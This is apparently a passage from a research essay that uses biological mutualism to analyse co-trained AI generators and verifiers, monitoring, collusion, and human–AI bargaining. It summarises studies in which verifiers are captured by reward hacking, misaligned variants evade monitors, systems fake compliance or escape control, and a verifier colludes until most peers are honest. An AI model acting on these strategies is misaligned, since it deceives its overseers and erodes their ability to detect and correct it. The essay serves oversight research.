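A rhizobium can leave many descendants while its host leaves few, so the two have separate interests. Two roles that share one set of weights can't have separate interests of this kind, because every copy of the model contains both. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes a biological equivalent, in which organisms that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger whole. Once the parts can reproduce only together, differences in their individual fitness matter less, and selection can act on the whole.

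On this view, always-yes collapse involves one model and one badly specified objective, so there is no second party to collude with. Calling the collapse "self-deception" would suggest that the model knows its answers are bad, which nobody has shown.

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) measured how much it matters whether a judge shares weights with the generator it scores. They trained an image generator on its own judgement of whether each image matched its prompt. In one version, the judge shared the generator's weights as they changed, and in the other it used a fixed copy of them. Neither version rewarded the judge for approving images, so the shared judge changed only as a side effect of training the generator.

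| Measure | Fixed judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval score | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change in DPG-Bench score | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Judge's ability to rank a fixed set of good and bad images (0.5 is chance) | Stayed at 0.812 | Fell to 0.630 |

GenEval and DPG-Bench are outside tests of how well images follow their prompts. The results show that shared weights can damage a judge even when it isn't rewarded for its verdicts, a comparison that was missing for text models. But about four-fifths of the fall in the GenEval score also happened with a judge that couldn't change, so most of the fall was ordinary, one-sided reward hacking.

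The premise is much stronger for components that can change separately. The coder and tester in *Code-A1* have separate weights and opposed rewards. The two agents in the peer-checking game have separate memories, and Cahyono could wipe one and leave the other intact.

In practice, two components can be treated as separate parties if the overseer can replace one without altering the other. If it can't, partner choice is impossible, and a penalty aimed at the verifier also changes the generator. When one model plays both roles, giving the roles different rewards, as in *V1*, changes what the model learns but doesn't make it two parties.

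Selfish genes such as the Segregation Distorter complex can harm other genes in the same fly because the fly's paired chromosomes separate when it makes sperm, which gives one a chance to gain at the other's expense. Two roles in one set of weights never separate, so selfish genes are not a counterexample here.

### A host that writes the rules

An overseer can withhold reward from a component much as a bean plant can withhold carbon from a nodule. Unlike any plant, the overseer can also set the reward for each action, wipe the component's memory, restore its old weights or run a thousand copies of it.

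These powers make the overseer more like a breeder. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use this comparison against Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make advanced AI selfish and eager to dominate. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many obedient dogs, because breeders decide which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich add that calling replicators "selfish" explains little when an intelligent agent does the selecting, but they accept that selection could favour selfishness if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision.

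Breeding can still go wrong. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research contrasts this with farm animals, which breeders selected for traits that did not weaken human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between controlled breeding and an open ecosystem useful, but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

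In co-training, an overseer has more power than a host but may have worse information. A dog breeder can watch the dogs directly, whereas an overseer may see the generator's work only through a verifier that training is also changing. The generator can therefore earn approval without doing good work. A host plant receives the nitrogen itself, so a nodule can't nourish it without supplying any.

### Leverage between humans and AI

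Mohseni asks what happens if the stronger partner no longer needs the weaker one. In his model, humans and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. Humans benefit from the relationship if their share exceeds h, the share that would leave them exactly as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, h is 0.25.

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them at most 1 − θ, because that is all their cooperation is worth to it. Both sides can gain from exchange only if

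θ < 1 − max(m, h)

where m is the share humans need to keep contributing. If m is 0.1 and h is 0.25, a mutually beneficial deal is possible until the AI can produce 75% of its output alone. Even before then, an AI with enough bargaining power might offer humans only 0.1, which would leave them worse off than before AI.

Humans can also have leverage if they can inflict large losses on the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. Once they have shrunk, humans stay better off than they were originally only if the AI cares about their welfare. If the AI's goals are insatiable, the care required approaches perfect alignment. Much of the conclusion depends on these assumptions, which the model doesn't derive.

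Alignment then has to survive competition among AI variants. Suppose an aligned variant leaves humans a share a, while a misaligned one keeps everything. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction f of its resources. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones spread when

fq < a

If a is 0.2 and f is 0.5, monitors must catch at least 40% of misaligned variants. The same comparison determines whether sanctions work in legumes.

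The outcome is less stable if the monitors come from the AI population. Mohseni assumes that detection falls in proportion to the share of variants that are misaligned. If detection starts at 80%, the tipping point in this example is 50% of the population. Misaligned variants die out below that share and take over above it.

Mohseni answers four general objections. Very unequal partnerships last in nature, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, but he argues that the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Economic growth could make humans cheap to support, and he accepts that less alignment might then be needed, but an AI that doesn't care about humans still has no reason to pay for their support.

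He also agrees that humans would lose nothing if AI left them alone. However, an AI that outbid them for land and energy could make them worse off without fighting. Laws might protect them, but the outcome would then depend on whoever enforces those laws, and that may be another AI.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe a more hopeful mechanism. AI systems that share weights or infrastructure can fail together, and humans may choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Helping humans then works as insurance, but only if humans can accurately identify the helpful systems and the systems can't easily restore themselves. Humans may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because everyone benefits from the checking while only some people do the work.

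Lo and Zhao also show that penalties can be too strong. In one example, helping humans reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, and evaluators misclassify 10% of systems. Faking compliance reduces growth by 15% and escaping control reduces it by 20%, but both avoid the penalty completely. Systems that genuinely comply grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Above that range, honest systems lose so much growth to false alarms that systems faking compliance grow faster.

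### AI agents that police one another

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies whether AI agents could keep one another aligned without human control. Its simulated economy has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and two farms must trade to make beer. Each farm then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. In every round, 40 farms die, and the farms that invested most in expansion are the most likely to replace them with copies of themselves.

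A language model runs each farm according to a short written constitution, which trading partners can read. The model revises the constitutions after each round, and the simulation sometimes overwrites a rule, so commitments to humans can weaken. Chassang ran ten simulations of 100 rounds for each of four starting constitutions.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to humans | Total sent to humans | Trades completed |
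|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse partners who don't | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Same restrictions, but relax them when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Farms that simply share are outcompeted because they expand more slowly. Refusing selfish partners helps, but a farm can drop that rule without losing anything if no one checks for it. The third constitution adds that check, which stops a few selfish farms from invading but not a larger group.

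Suppose strict enforcers send half their beer to humans, a share u of farms is selfish, and each type can trade only with its own kind. Enforcers then invest 0.5(1 − u) on average, while selfish farms invest u. Enforcers therefore grow faster and win only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

Enforcers that wait for a large majority avoid this disadvantage. In Chassang's theoretical version, they trade with everyone and send humans nothing while they are a minority, so they expand as fast as selfish farms. In this example, they can start refusing selfish partners once they make up half the population and start sharing at two-thirds. Chassang proves that, with only these two types and very rare mutations, the population consists entirely of these enforcers at least half the time.

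The language-model version was less strict. Its farms still sent humans 30% when a partner made no commitment to share, and they applied all their trading rules only if average sharing in the previous round was above 40%. This version did better than the other constitutions, but the share sent to humans declined over time. Its advantage over the other enforcers in total beer sent had borderline statistical significance, with p-values around 5%. The approach assumes that agents can read one another's constitutions and that each producer needs the others.

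### What carries over to components

Both Mohseni and Chassang study populations of AI systems that spread by acquiring resources. Co-trained components don't spread this way. The overseer sets their training signal and decides which ones to copy, so the numerical thresholds from these studies don't apply to them directly.

Choosing monitors from the population they monitor may still be dangerous in AI training. If several verifiers train together and colluding ones don't report each other, detection could fall as collusion spreads. Mohseni's remedy is to use monitors from outside the population. In AI training, these would be verifiers that train separately and have no share in the group's reward.

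Chassang's model also shows why honest agents can be at a disadvantage when they are in the minority. A verifier that rejects unsupported work may lose reward in a group that approves everything, just as a lone enforcer loses trade. But an overseer can remove that disadvantage by rewarding evidence, as PROVE did, and then an honest agent doesn't need most of the group to be honest too.

An overseer should be wary of copying the waiting strategy. A verifier that colluded until most others were honest would look exactly like an ordinary colluder and give the overseer bad verdicts in the meantime.

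### What the biology adds

Economists already have theories of penalties, bribes and collusion between supervisors and agents. The theory of reward hacking explains why a high score can accompany bad work. The basic condition for a sanction to work can also be derived by comparing gains and losses, without the biology. If the biology adds anything, it is probably more specific predictions about partnerships.

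| Possible addition | Biological evidence | Closest AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The unit of sanction | Cheats can shelter in nodules they share with cooperators | PROVE scores each verdict separately, but no one compared this with a group penalty |
| Transmission | Phages and algae evolved differently depending on how they spread | Cahyono replaced partners, but their weights didn't change |
| Decay of enforcement | Hosts may lose costly sanctions when cheats are rare | Chen and Pan found that a fixed judge became unreliable, but not through disuse |

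Economists also consider the unit of sanction when they study incentives in teams. A direct test of its effect would be to train some pairs of components with a joint penalty and others with individual penalties, keeping the total penalty equal.

The equivalent experiment for transmission would keep some pairs together throughout training and reshuffle others. The biology suggests that reshuffling would weaken a partnership by making each partner's success depend less on the other's. Tirole's advice to rotate supervisors suggests the same result, for a different reason. But both predictions could fail if every new partner shares the same reward for approval, or if components learn a habit that works with any partner, as Cahyono's agents seemed to do.

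Decay of enforcement is the most distinctive candidate for a parallel with biology. As Chen and Pan's generator changed, the correlation between the fixed judge's scores and those of outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18. They then ran five training rounds, updating the judge on its own labels between rounds. Each update helped only briefly, and the best correlation in a round fell from 0.50 to 0.19. This resembles a sanction losing its effect, although the fixed judge kept its ability and the generator moved towards images that the judge scored inaccurately.

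Outside information worked much better. Chen and Pan froze the judge after a short warm-up and used outside scorers on just one-sixteenth of the images, choosing those on which the generator's still-changing judgement had drifted furthest from the frozen judge's. The resulting model outperformed one trained with an outside judge on every image. Targeted checks also did better than the same number of checks at a fixed rate, so an overseer with few audits may gain by choosing carefully where to use them.

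The biological prediction that enforcement decays when cheating is rare remains untested in AI training. Developers could keep training a verifier on work that contains almost no cheating, then test it on the kinds of cheating it used to catch. If it missed more of them than a copy whose training still included cheating, the rarity of cheating would have caused the decay. It might then be worth keeping a small, steady supply of known cheats in the training data, even when the generator appears honest.
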